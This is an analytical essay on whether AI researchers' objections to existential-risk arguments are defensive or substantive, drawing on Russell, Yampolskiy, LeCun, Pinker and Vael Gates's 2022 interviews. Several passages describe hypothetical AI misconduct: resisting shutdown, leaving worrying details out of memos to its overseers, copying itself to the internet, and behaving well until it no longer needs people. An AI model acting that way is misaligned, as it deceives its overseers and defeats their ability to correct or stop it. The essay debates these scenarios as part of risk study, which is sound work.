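The panel had reasons to think that superhuman robots would not arrive soon. Its members were looking about fifteen years ahead, and each system they knew had taken years of specialised work and did one kind of job. But they gave no reason for thinking that such robots were probably impossible, and their task did not require them to take a view on that.

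The panel may simply have been correcting bad journalism. The disputed paragraph begins with the frightening machines of films and novels, and the summary contrasts the panel's findings with the more fantastic predictions in the popular press. Readers who expected a robot uprising needed to hear that no machine yet had lasting goals of its own. Russell takes "a race of superhuman robots" to mean AI that outperforms people, but the phrase describes a narrower idea. Someone thinking of *The Terminator* could add "or probably even possible" without meaning that no computer will ever outthink a human.

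It is not absurd for an AI researcher to doubt that superintelligence is possible. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that the field is far from a consensus that it is, but accepts that extinction by a rogue system cannot be ruled out.

Press coverage does not explain everything in the report, because the panel itself connected public fear with harm to AI. In the chapter on policy, it warned that misunderstanding, "especially against a background of scare-mongering", could turn people against technologies that would benefit everyone. It called this a tragic mistake and thought regulation that stifled innovation would be just as counterproductive. Two of the panel's members, Etzioni and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, had also argued publicly against warnings about AI risk.

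Yet in the same chapter, the panel calls for more money to study AI's effects on society. It also asks the government to remove legal obstacles that might stop journalists and academics from taking companies' AI systems apart to look for unfairness and security problems. It probably would not have asked for that if it only wanted critics to go away. Russell could have settled the matter most directly by asking the 17 members what they meant, but he does not mention doing so.

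### Fear for funding and fear of regulation

There are few documented cases of money or regulation influencing what AI researchers said about risk, although many people assert that it did. One is the AI100 chapter, which shows that a group of prominent researchers worried about how the public and regulators would react to frightening stories. It does not show that this worry lowered their estimate of the danger.

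AI100 also describes how Google, Facebook and Amazon lobbied the US government not to class them as critical to the economy. The companies argued that this would make regulation more likely and slow down their products. But the dispute was about cybersecurity, and what a company tells the government is poor evidence of what its ML researchers believe about extinction.

The closest thing to direct evidence is Yampolskiy's account of senior researchers who, worried about the field's funding, got in touch about the paper on malicious AI. His account is first-hand, since he was one of the paper's two authors, but he does not name or quote the researchers, and the paper came out anyway. He also admits that, as a safety researcher, he would benefit if his field flourished.

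Yampolskiy lists "Keep it Quiet" among the common objections to discussing AI risk. People who raise it say that public warnings could cost researchers their grants, bring in regulators and start another AI winter. Someone could raise this objection while privately thinking the danger was large, so it is weak evidence for the defensiveness hypothesis.

Other claims are conjecture. Yampolskiy compares the AI industry with tobacco companies, which assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe, and with oil companies, which denied their effect on the climate even though they knew about it. Investigators could show what those companies knew because they had internal documents, but Yampolskiy cites no such documents from an AI company.

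Money has encouraged researchers to exaggerate what AI could become at some times and to play it down at others. Simon's generation raised money by exaggerating, but after the crash of the late 1980s, modesty was the better strategy. A researcher whose claims depended only on funding would have talked confidently about human-level machines in 1965 and dismissed them in 1995, without having learned anything new about whether they were possible.

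### Whether the motive survives

By 2026 the old stigma had largely gone. Frontier laboratories were openly trying to build machines more capable than people, and they raised enormous sums while some of their leaders warned of catastrophe. Some critics regard these warnings as advertising. The warnings have not driven investors away, so researchers at these companies have little reason to believe that talk of extinction will bring on another AI winter.

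Fear of regulation is more likely to have persisted. Ng, for example, has said he worries about regulators stifling innovation. A legal limit on the most advanced systems could end a researcher's project no matter how much money her employer had. University researchers and small companies might also have to follow rules written with OpenAI in mind, without the investment OpenAI has received.

Some researchers may also fear the next bust. Bushell notes that people are again arguing over whether AI is a financial bubble. If it is, the public may later remember the promises of superintelligence and the warnings about it as part of the same exaggeration, so researchers who expect that have a reason to play down both.

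Many researchers became more worried about AI risk once warnings no longer seemed to threaten their funding. This is what we would expect if fear for funding had been the main cause of their earlier dismissiveness. But AI also became far more capable during the same years, so researchers who had been waiting for evidence would have changed their minds at about the same time.

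## Defensive objections and substantive ones

A defensive objection is one that somebody holds or voices because it protects them or their field, whether or not it is true. A substantive objection identifies a premise of a risk argument and gives a reason to reject it. The same objection can be both. For example, a researcher who dreads regulation may still be right that AI is safe. Her dread might explain why she looked for a flaw in the risk arguments, but if she found one, other people can check it.

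The genetic fallacy is judging whether a belief is true by how someone came to hold it. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the structure of benzene while dozing by the fire, when he dreamed of a snake seizing its own tail. A daydream is a very poor reason to believe anything about molecules, but benzene is a ring. People commit the genetic fallacy about AI if they conclude that the danger must be real because those who deny it have careers to protect, or that there is no danger because those who warn of it belong to an odd movement.

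### When motives matter

An expert's motives matter when people have to take the expert's word. An official who cannot follow the technical arguments for AI risk may know only that an expert has dismissed them, and she has to decide how much that should reassure her.

Suppose, to invent an example, that she starts by giving a danger a 10% chance of being real. A candid expert would dismiss a real danger 20% of the time, through honest error, and an unreal one 90% of the time. If a candid expert dismisses this danger, the chance that it is real falls to

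(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.02 / 0.83 ≈ 2.4%.

The chance that a danger is real, given that an expert dismisses it, is the chance that it is real and the expert dismisses it, divided by the chance that the expert dismisses it whether or not it is real.

A defensive expert dismisses unreal dangers just as often, but he also dismisses 80% of the real ones. After hearing from him, the official should put the chance at

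(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.89 ≈ 9%.

The defensive expert has told her almost nothing, because he would probably have dismissed the risk whether or not it was real. His dismissal is still weak evidence of safety, so it lowered her estimate slightly rather than raising it. If she cannot tell which kind of expert she is listening to, and thinks the two equally likely, her estimate should be about 6%.

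It would take about thirteen defensive experts, all judging independently, to reassure her as much as one candid expert. Colleagues who have the same thing to lose do not judge independently, so in practice thirteen would not be enough.

All this applies when the official has only the expert's word to go on. If the expert points to a faulty step in an argument and the official can get somebody to check it, the expert's motive matters much less. It can still affect which arguments he mentions, since a defensive expert has little reason to volunteer the flaws in his own side's case. That is a good reason to hear from somebody with the opposite motive as well.

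### Marks of defensiveness

Nobody can see directly why another person raises an objection, but five habits of argument are grounds for suspicion. All five can mislead.

People who want to reject a conclusion often do so without saying which premise is false. Yampolskiy has collected words that sceptics use about warnings of AI risk, including "comical", "magical thinking" and "technopanic", none of which identifies a mistake. But a researcher with thirty seconds on the radio may use such a word as shorthand for an argument she could give in full.

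Some critics name no premise because they are not disputing the size of the risk. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) reconstructs the Distraction Argument, which holds that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does by increasing hype and investment and letting technology executives dominate the policy debate. The paper replies that there is no evidence that such talk caused the investment, since the success of ChatGPT explains it more simply. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru regards talk of extinction as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies, so her objection is hard to explain as an attempt to protect those companies.

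Another mark of a defensive objection is an attack on the motives or credentials of the people giving the warning. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said the words in its title about AI leaders who talk of doomsday. Huang is not an ML researcher, and his company sells the chips that AI runs on. Yet a remark about motives can be a fair reply to somebody who has offered only their authority, for the reason shown by the example of the official's sums, and a person who attacks motives may also have good arguments.

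Holding risks and benefits to different standards is also suspicious, but sometimes it follows from a view about who bears the burden of proof. Yampolskiy thinks developers must show that their systems are safe. A researcher who thinks the government must show that a technology is dangerous before restricting it will ask for more evidence of harm than of benefit, and she would apply the same standard to other technologies, such as a new fertiliser.

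Defensive people may also switch objections whenever they get an answer. A researcher says that nobody can build superintelligence, then that it is centuries away, then that we could switch it off, without ever conceding a point. But an honest critic may also have several separate doubts, because a risk argument fails if any one of its necessary premises is false. To tell the two apart, it helps to ask whether the researcher still believes the objection he has just dropped.

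The last sign is that no evidence would change the person's mind. Huang put the chance of doomsday at 0%. If the official had started from 0% instead of 10%, no testimony or experiment could have changed her estimate, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. But people often say "zero" when they mean "too small to bother with". Believers can show this sign too. Yampolskiy writes that an intelligent person can hardly study the best literature on AI risk and remain unconvinced.

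### The argument under attack

Having the premises written down makes it easier to tell whether an objection is substantive. Swoboda and colleagues set out the usual argument for extinction by misaligned AI roughly as follows.

1. People cannot specify exactly what they want an AI system to do.
2. Whatever its final goal, the system will probably adopt instrumental goals, such as staying in operation and gathering resources.
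3. AI may improve itself, perhaps quickly, until it is far more intelligent than people.
4. When people notice that it is doing the wrong thing and try to correct it, it will resist.
5. A superintelligent system would foresee their attempts and defeat them.

Michael Shermer, who founded the Skeptics Society, objects to the length of such chains. Yampolskiy quotes him pointing out that the disaster does not happen if even one link fails. If each of the five claims has an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. At 50% each, it is about 3%. This is a substantive objection, and Shermer can make it without saying which link is weak. The best reply is that there are other routes to catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues describe one in which people use AI to make biological or chemical weapons, which requires no machine with goals of its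 own.

Russell has collected objections for years. In a passage of *Human Compatible* that Yampolskiy also quotes, he sorts technical audiences' reactions into denial, deflection (the problem is real, but we shouldn't try to solve it) and instant solutions. He grants that some denials have substance and that some instant solutions come close to the central problem.

### Just switch it off

Russell thinks the most common reply from AI researchers may be that we can simply switch the system off. Alan Turing had earlier suggested turning off the power "at strategic moments", without much confidence that it would be enough. Russell answers that a superintelligent system would anticipate this and take precautions, because it cannot do its job when it is off. He compares the plan to beating AlphaGo, the champion Go program, by simply putting stones on the right squares.

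The comparison is not quite fair. AlphaGo is almost unbeatable at Go, but it cannot stop a person from unplugging it. Better planning helps a machine only if it can act on its plans, and people decide what to connect it to. Yampolskiy replies that computer viruses are far less intelligent than people, yet nobody can simply turn them off once they have spread.

The disagreement over switching off a dangerous system is about whether it could copy itself or make itself indispensable before anyone wanted to stop it. Explaining why it couldn't is a substantive objection. A researcher who says "just switch it off" and changes the subject may be defensive, or may never have heard the reply that it could be too late by then.

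### Calculators did not take over

One objection is that calculators are far better than people at arithmetic and have never threatened anybody, so there is no reason to fear superhuman AI. Russell lists this among the arguments that hardly merit refutation. The risk argument is about systems that pursue objectives in the world, and a calculator has no goals, makes no plans and acts only when somebody presses a key.

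A better argument is that for decades people have built machines that outperform them at one task after another, and none of these machines has shown any ambition. Perhaps ability and ambition are different things, and engineers can keep increasing ability without creating ambition. That would contradict the claim about instrumental goals. The argument was quite persuasive when the best AI systems only recognised faces or translated sentences. It is less persuasive now that companies sell agents for their ability to pursue a goal for hours without supervision.

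Russell also quotes the argument that machines will never kill millions of people because they never have. That record is somewhat reassuring about ordinary accidents but much less so about extinction, because an earlier extinction would have left nobody to remember it.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He was questioning the urgency of the problem, not whether it could arise. Stuart Russell replies that when to start depends on both how far off the danger is and how long a solution takes. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, he argues, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to start work. He adds that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas many people are trying to build more capable AI. He thinks a closer comparison would be a plan to move everyone to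 Mars without asking what they would breathe.

Ng's side has a decent answer to the asteroid analogy. Astronomers would know the asteroid's mass and path, so engineers could start on the right problem at once. Researchers who tried to make superintelligence safe in 2015 did not know what kind of machine it would be, and might have spent years on methods that did not apply to it. Yampolskiy records this objection too and answers it by pointing to safety papers that he and other researchers have published, but the existence of those papers does not show that they will help.

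Ng's Mars comparison looks weaker now because it was a claim about time, and AI has improved much faster than it implied. But it was a respectable kind of objection, because events could prove it wrong. He later gave a different reason for not worrying, that ChatGPT had behaved well when he tried to provoke it. That could be seen as switching objections, but it could equally be how someone who cares about evidence responds once he has a system he can test.

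### Luddites and the benefits of AI

Oren Etzioni compares people worried about AI to machine-breaking weavers. The comparison offers an explanation for their fear but does not address the five premises. Russell calls it a "classic ad hominem argument". It also commits the genetic fallacy, since weavers could fear a loom that really was about to ruin them.

Etzioni also complained that gloomy predictions leave out the benefits of AI, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, similarly told Elon Musk that arguing against AI means arguing against safer cars. Russell thinks this is backwards, because nobody would be building AI if it had no benefits. He adds that people may never get those benefits if they do not deal with the risks. After Chernobyl, for example, the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the earlier rate.

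Etzioni could accept the nuclear example and draw the opposite lesson. Many supporters of nuclear power think public fear did more damage than the accidents, because it kept countries burning coal. If they are right, exaggerated warnings can lead to deaths. This is a serious argument about how strongly to warn people, but it applies to AI only if the warnings about AI are exaggerated, which is the point in dispute.

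Etzioni had already thought about dangerous machines when he made the Luddite remark, and Yampolskiy points out that he was an early leader in AI safety. In 1994 Etzioni and Daniel Weld published *The First Law of Robotics (a Call to Arms)*, on how to stop software agents from doing harm.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a broader objection in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to matter about as much as electricity or the internet did, and to spread as gradually. Researchers may improve their methods quickly, but companies then have to turn them into products, and hospitals, banks and governments have to reorganise their work around those products. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because their owners had to redesign the buildings first.

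Narayanan and Kapoor also separate intelligence from power. A system can be extremely capable and still have only the access people give it, and people can limit that access, monitor what the system does and require human approval, as they already do with other dangerous equipment. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a machine would ever follow an instruction so literally that it wrecked the world, because a system that misunderstood people so badly would fail at small jobs and nobody would trust it with large ones.

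Narayanan and Kapoor make substantive objections to the claims that AI will quickly surpass people and that people will be unable to correct it. They say which premises they reject, and anyone can compare their prediction of slow adoption with what happens each year.

One reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that the most dangerous user of a new AI model may be the company that made it. A frontier laboratory can use a model for AI research the day it is ready, without waiting for institutions such as hospitals to adapt. Another reply is that good behaviour in small jobs proves little if the system knows that people are watching. *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast by the AI Futures Project, includes a scenario in which an AI behaves perfectly until it no longer needs people. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the AI would have to keep up the act in many different jobs while people actively tried to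 catch it. How likely it is to succeed depends on how good people become at detecting such deception.

### The hard case of Yann LeCun

LeCun is the hardest of these critics to classify, because he mixes technical reasons with personal abuse, often in the same interview.

LeCun's best-known technical objection concerns instrumental goals. Yampolskiy quotes him on a robot that, told to fetch coffee, destroys everything in its way and stops anyone from turning it off. LeCun says that engineers would have to be both "extremely talented" and "extremely stupid and careless" to build it, since they would have left out obvious safeguards. Russell usually answers that the drive to survive arises by itself as a means to any goal. This does not fully answer the objection, because LeCun can admit that such drives might arise and still say that competent engineers would restrain them. Those who fear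 AI reply that nobody yet knows how to restrain a machine cleverer than its designers.

Both sides can use the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 as evidence. LeCun told Forlini that it was "totally preventable", and blamed bad test environments at laboratories that do not understand cybersecurity. He may well be right, but his explanation damages his argument about the coffee robot, because OpenAI employs some of the most talented engineers in the world and, on his own account, they left out obvious safeguards. He also said that the agents did just what people had asked, which is close to Russell's worry about incomplete instructions.

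He gave more reasons in Seoul that October, 박 reported. He said that engineers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, and that with proper standards AI would be safer to develop than jet aircraft. Jets are a reasonable example of a frightening machine made safe, partly because investigators studied decades of crashes, but a loss of control over AI might leave no one able to study it. LeCun would say that AI will improve gradually, so there will be small failures first, and the July break-in could count as one.

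LeCun claims that today's AI mostly replays human knowledge, except in mathematics and software. That exception is awkward because AI research consists largely of both. His claim also offers no reassurance about the systems he wants to build himself. He told his audience that robots will need a completely new kind of AI that can predict what comes next and do things nobody trained it to do. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, notes that LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is developing such "world models" for industry. LeCun therefore profits if people believe that language models are a dead end. Readers have reason not to accept his claim on his word alone, though his financial interest doesn't show that it is false.

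His other remarks to Forlini are of a different kind. He called Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, "completely deluded" and later "crazy". He described effective altruism, a philosophical movement much concerned with AI risk, as "super toxic", and said that its adherents in the laboratories suffer from paranoia. He also pointed out that Amodei's sister is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded two charities aligned with the movement. (Amodei denies being an adherent.)

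None of this bears on whether AI is dangerous, but some of it affects how much weight testimony deserves. If people who already fear AI are especially likely to take jobs in AI safety, their agreement with one another is weaker evidence than it seems. But LeCun's accusation of an agenda fits poorly with his accusation of paranoia, because a paranoid person believes what they are saying. Forlini notes that some safety staff have sought counselling or taken time off because they feared their work could do serious harm, and they presumably believe what they are saying too.

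LeCun also complained that executives who say AI could kill everyone are frightening the public and hurting the industry. He called it "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". He is openly worried about the field's reputation, as the defensiveness hypothesis predicts. But he also worries about the frightened public, and anyone who sincerely thought the warnings were false would be annoyed by the damage they did. He clearly shows at least one of the five marks, attacking motives, but he also names premises and says what is wrong with them. It is sensible to ignore his remarks about Amodei and answer the ones about engineering.

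### An objection from outside the profession

Steven Pinker is a useful comparison because he is a Harvard psychologist with no career in machine learning to protect. He has doubted the risk arguments at least since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. Russell criticised two of his reasons in 2019. The first was that people who imagine AI seizing power are projecting "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Russell gives this the same answer he gives LeCun. The second was that advanced societies have a culture of safety that will deal with serious risks. Russell replied that such a culture consists of people pointing out what could go wrong.

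The dispute resumed in September 2026, when Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker had called fears of extinction preposterous. Alexander accused him of spreading personal attacks, such as the suggestion that people fear AI because they are male, or that they cannot be trusted because they live unconventionally. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined the debate and denied the charge, writing that attacking an idea "should not be confused with attacking a person".

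Pinker mainly argues that it is wrong to treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals to people to machines and ends in omniscience. He sees an intelligent system as a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. If he is right, the claim that AI will improve itself far beyond human intelligence is confused. The writer Kevin Kelly has gone further and called "smarter than humans" meaningless. Russell replies to Kelly that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people but have not benefited much from them.

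Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answers that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, however philosophers define the word, and that nobody has given a good reason why progress should stop just short of human ability. He points out that the AI models that translate best also tend to be the best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, so their abilities seem to rise together. He also reviews Pinker's record, including a 2022 argument between the two men about language models that could not add one trophy to two. Alexander expected larger models to overcome such failures and Pinker did not. Later models could add the trophies easily, and by October 2026 an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

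Pinker's bad forecasts are a reason to trust his next one less, but they do not refute his point about experiments. However fast a machine thinks, it may still have to wait for a cell culture to grow or a factory to be built, and that could slow the runaway self-improvement that many risk arguments describe. But a machine would not need to be omniscient to be dangerous, just as people have wiped out many species while knowing very little about them.

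In November, Pinker (2026) replied at length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* He mocks the *AI 2027* scenario in which an AI releases biological weapons in 2030 and sends drones after the survivors, and he notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in the novelist's voice, picks out Pinker's description of such figures as "moods with decimal points". The criticism is fair, since nobody can calculate a rate from past extinctions, but it also applies to very low estimates.

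According to Robbins, Pinker also argues that AI will keep depending on chips and electricity that people produce, which gives people leverage over it. This is a substantive objection to the claim that a superintelligent system would defeat every attempt to stop it. Alexander answers that people will hand over control voluntarily. Robbins remarks that Pinker and Alexander agree on much, since both think AI is dangerous and needs regulation.

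Pinker's arguments overlap with LeCun's, although he has no professional identity as an ML researcher. So a person can arrive at these objections without the motive that the defensiveness hypothesis describes. But Pinker has a different stake in the question, because he has written books arguing that the world is getting better, and human extinction would contradict that argument.

### Scepticism and denial

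Yampolskiy's 2021 survey sorts objections to AI risk into six groups: priorities, technical matters, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. The technical group is the largest, with thirteen entries, including the objection that we could switch the machine off and LeCun's point about drives. The ethics group includes the view that it would be fine for smarter beings to replace us, which Yampolskiy says some AI researchers hold.

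Five of the groups are useful because they classify objections by subject. "Biased objections" instead classifies them by an alleged fault in the people who raise them. Yampolskiy includes in this group the argument that most AI researchers are not worried. That argument is an appeal to expert testimony. It may be weak or out of date, but an unbiased person could make it.

The larger problem is Yampolskiy's comparison of AI risk sceptics with people who deny climate change. He adapts descriptions of climate change deniers to define AI risk denial as rejecting, or doubting without good reason, "the scientific consensus on AI risk". He means the consensus of the AI safety community, which many people join because they are already worried, whereas the consensus on climate change is among climate scientists in general. Yampolskiy writes that most mainstream AI researchers were sceptical, but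 dismisses this on the grounds that facts are not subject to a vote. If so, it is unclear why doubting the safety community's consensus should count as denial.

The evidence also differs. Climate scientists can test their models against long temperature records. Yampolskiy concedes that the evidence about future superintelligent systems is weaker, because they do not exist and so cannot be tested. He therefore calls doubts about future systems scepticism and only doubts about existing systems denial. Yet he later uses "denialism" for both. He then recommends education as the cure, which assumes that anyone who remains unconvinced has not understood.

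Yampolskiy is right that waiting for complete proof before taking any precaution would be foolish in either case, and that companies could use honest doubts for their own ends, as oil companies did. He quotes the risk researcher Seth Baum's suggestion that sceptics turn down invitations to speak where others would use their remarks as a political tool. A sceptic can follow that advice without changing her mind about AI.

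A survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), also draws the parallel with climate scepticism, but its main finding points to unfamiliarity as a more ordinary explanation. The experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Some of them may have avoided the subject because it was unpleasant. Others had probably been busy with other work and might change their minds if someone took them through the arguments.

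## What researchers say when they are shown the risk arguments

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 researchers about the dangers of advanced AI and asked most of them to judge two risk arguments. ChatGPT had not yet been released, and few of the researchers had thought much about where AI might be in fifty years. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates chose 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. About two-thirds worked in universities, and PhD students were the largest group.

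Severin Field, a research fellow in Cambridge, later surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and gave them a short text to read. Unlike Gates's long conversations, the survey had a comparison group, but it took only a few minutes of each person's time.

### An AI that runs a company

Gates built both arguments around an imaginary AI chief executive. Its owner tells it to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. The first argument, about misalignment, is that very intelligent systems will not do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous.

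The second argument, about instrumental convergence, is that a very intelligent system would have an incentive to stop people from switching it off or limiting it, which is also dangerous. For example, an AI might notice that some of its plans fail because people shut it down. If its owners approve plans by reading a one-page memo, it could leave out whatever might worry them.

For each argument, 55 people accepted it at some point in the conversation. Another 40 never accepted the first and 36 never accepted the second, and the rest gave no usable answer. Since 58 called the first argument invalid at some point, at least 18 must have both accepted and rejected it within the hour. People who had already decided to dismiss the danger would probably not have done that, though some may have agreed briefly out of politeness.

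Those who rejected the first argument most often said that engineers would solve the problem in their normal work. Others said that people are not perfectly aligned with one another either, that testing would catch the failures, that nobody would write such a bad objective, or that perfect alignment is unnecessary. Those who rejected the second most often replied that designers would not give a system an objective with that effect, and that people or other AI systems would keep watch. These objections address the substance of the arguments, whether or not they are right. Seventeen people worried more about the misuse of AI. Russia invaded Ukraine while Gates was conducting the interviews, and eleven people thought that other threats to humanity were worse.

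About a fifth of the researchers thought that humanity would never build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people at most mental work. They usually said that they could not see current progress leading to it. In *Risks from Advanced AI (June 2022)*, a talk at Stanford, someone asked Gates about researchers' incentives to talk up AI. Gates said the results had not been adjusted for them, but was surprised by how many people expected AGI never to arrive. Researchers who wanted to sell their field would be more likely to exaggerate what it can achieve. But a researcher who thinks AGI is impossible has no need to worry about it, which is close to what Russell suspected of the AI100 panel.

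Three-quarters of the researchers had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Of the roughly 57 who had not heard of alignment, 30 (about half) accepted the first argument when Gates explained it, compared with a little under two-thirds of those who already knew the term. Many researchers therefore had no strong resistance to the idea and had just never come across it. However, nobody recorded what they thought beforehand, so it is unclear from the interviews how many of them the explanation persuaded.

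### Agreeing with the argument but declining the work

Gates also asked some of the researchers whether they would work on alignment. Of the 55 with a recorded answer, three already did and 13 were interested, though nearly all of the 13 first wanted to learn more or wanted a specific research question or some incentive. Thirty said no, because they had other interests and skills, did not work at the forefront of AI, or wanted to see examples of the danger in existing systems. Many researchers also assumed that companies, governments or society at large were already dealing with the problem, or would be by the time it became urgent.

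Fifty people gave an opinion on both the first argument and the prospect of working on the problem. Of those who accepted the argument, 68% declined to work on the problem, compared with 69% of those who did not. The sample is small, but accepting the argument seems to have made little difference.

People who accept the argument but decline to work on the problem are not necessarily being defensive. An oncologist can take malaria seriously without retraining to fight it, and a PhD student three years into a thesis on image recognition cannot easily change subject. The belief that others have the problem in hand is comforting, but it is also a factual claim. In 2022 it was not very accurate, since far fewer people were working on the safety of advanced AI than on making AI more capable. But a researcher who had never heard of alignment could easily have been unaware of that.

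### Five months later

In July 2022, Gates e-mailed 86 of the researchers again, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to do something new at work.

Researchers could answer the question about beliefs only with yes or no, so their answers do not show what the effect was. A researcher who later found a better reason to dismiss the danger could truthfully have said yes. About 60% of those who had not accepted the first argument reported a lasting effect, compared with 45% of those who had. Perhaps they found the argument more convincing over time, or perhaps they had just enjoyed an unusual conversation.

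The new actions are also hard to interpret. None of the people who had expressed interest in alignment research reported taking any. The 12 people who did report new actions had all either turned the idea down or given no answer about it, and almost none of them had heard of alignment before. This could be chance with so few people, but it suggests that what researchers tell an interviewer doesn't reliably predict what they will do.

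Gates asked 58 of the 97 researchers whether they had changed their minds about anything, and 24 (41%) said yes. That percentage is too high as an estimate for the whole group, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds, especially if they seemed frustrated. If none of the other 39 had changed their minds, the figure would be 25%. Gates also tended to skip the question about alignment work with people who had rejected the arguments, so the study has the least information about the people most likely to be defensive.

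### Three researchers in their own words

The transcripts include some irritation. In one that Gates posted on the forum LessWrong, the interviewer suggests that an AI model could learn from the writing of a single person. The researcher replies that this would be a very large amount of text, using the word "very" eight times, and asks, "do you have any scope of understanding for how much text that is?" A forum reader who followed the arithmetic in the transcript thought that all eight were justified, though the reply sounds like an expert putting an outsider in their place. Along with the irritation, the researcher gave a substantive reason for not fearing GPT-3, the best-known language model of the time, saying it was too incoherent to stick to a plan.

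Other researchers responded very differently. In *Interview with cvgig* (2022), an anonymous computational neuroscientist answered the first argument with "I completely agree", and doubted that any company or society could even settle on an AI's objective. The researcher was sceptical that companies could reach AGI by building ever larger models, but added that they did not want to do that kind of work, "which is maybe biasing my response". They also blamed the field's funding and incentives for rewarding small gains in performance over understanding. Even so, they thought climate change, a pandemic or nuclear war was much more likely than AI to make society collapse.

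In *Interview with David Duvenaud* (Gates, 2022), Duvenaud, a professor at the University of Toronto, guesses that status is his main motive and says that many academics have "pretty flimsy stories" about why they work on their topics. He says he was "a little ashamed" of having abandoned some research on AI safety halfway through. He also describes someone who was developing AI tools that could be used to control people and would not acknowledge the potential problems. This is one of the few reports of possible denial in this material, but it is second-hand and concerns people using AI for surveillance and control, not extinction.

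Duvenaud had already spent hundreds of hours thinking about AGI and was worried about it, so his interview does not show how a sceptic reacts. Gates did not put the two arguments to him. The interview is useful mainly for Duvenaud's remark about motives in general: "I don't think our motivations are very clear to us." If he is right, even honest researchers might not be able to tell an interviewer whether they were being defensive.

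Gates asked Duvenaud what motivated him because that question was on the original list. It came closest to asking about professional identity, but Gates dropped it after the early interviews, and only 22 people have a recorded answer.

Gates also asked some of the researchers what they would change about their colleagues' attitudes to AI. Of the 41 who answered, 18 wanted colleagues to care more about ethics or safety, and 13 thought that AI was overhyped. Researchers intent on defending their field would be unlikely to volunteer such criticism. But researchers also often complained about the public's fear of Terminator-like machines, and when Gates asked about the risks of AI, some worried about harm to the profession itself, including another AI winter.

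### An interviewer with a cause

Gates was not a neutral interviewer. In the Stanford talk, Gates described a "very good possibility that we'll die early from AGI" and hoped that more researchers would take up alignment. Gates later founded Arkose, a nonprofit for ML researchers interested in AI safety, according to Gates's profile on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI. Gates often argued back during the interviews. For example, when people said they could physically stop a dangerous AI, Gates replied that it might foresee this and copy itself to the internet.

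Some of the people who agreed with the arguments may have been worn down, or may have been polite to someone who was paying them. Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% of the conference researchers replied to the invitation, and thought that those who did were unusually friendly and sociable. The invitation did not mention AI safety, so people who disliked the subject had no particular reason to stay away. The analysis is also weakened by its labelling, because one helper labelled most of the answers and, although Gates made some corrections, nobody checked all the labels.

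In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates compares the interviews to therapy and suggests that the relationship between interviewer and researcher affects how open the researcher is, whatever the quality of the arguments. Gates came across as friendly, knew the field and had a post at Stanford. This makes the 51% harder to interpret, because Gates may have informed researchers who did not know the arguments, or the arguments may have felt less threatening coming from a friendly near-colleague.

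Gates's own impressions were not always accurate. In the talk, which covered 86 of the interviews, Gates said that researchers had been much less agreeable about the second argument than the first, partly because it implied that AI was really dangerous. This difference would have supported the defensiveness hypothesis, but in the final counts, which include the other 11 interviews, the same number of people accepted each argument. If Gates, who had just spent a month interviewing researchers, could remember a resistance that the counts do not show, Krueger's impression of ten years of conversations also deserves some caution.

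### Whether the most invested researchers resisted most

In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates found that researchers who rejected the arguments had lower h-indices on average. (A researcher with an h-index of 20 has written 20 papers that have each been cited at least 20 times.) Academics at higher-ranked universities were also more likely to accept both arguments, with a correlation of 0.37 among 67 people. If researchers are protecting their professional identity, one might expect the opposite, that those with the most invested in the field would resist most.

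This is evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis, but not strong evidence. The analysis tested many correlations without correcting for multiple comparisons, so some would look impressive by chance. Good universities are also more likely to have a safety researcher on the staff. And success doesn't measure how strongly someone identifies with the field. An eminent professor may be secure enough to hear that the field is dangerous, while a struggling student may find the criticism too much to take.

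A comparison between specialities is more informative, since defensive researchers should object less to an argument that isn't about their own work. Both of Gates's arguments are about systems that pursue objectives. Researchers in reinforcement learning build such systems, training them with rewards for doing well. The arguments apply much less to researchers in computer vision, who teach machines to interpret images. Yet only 30% of the reinforcement learning researchers did not accept the first argument, compared with 57% of those in computer vision. For the second argument, the figures were 42% and 47%.

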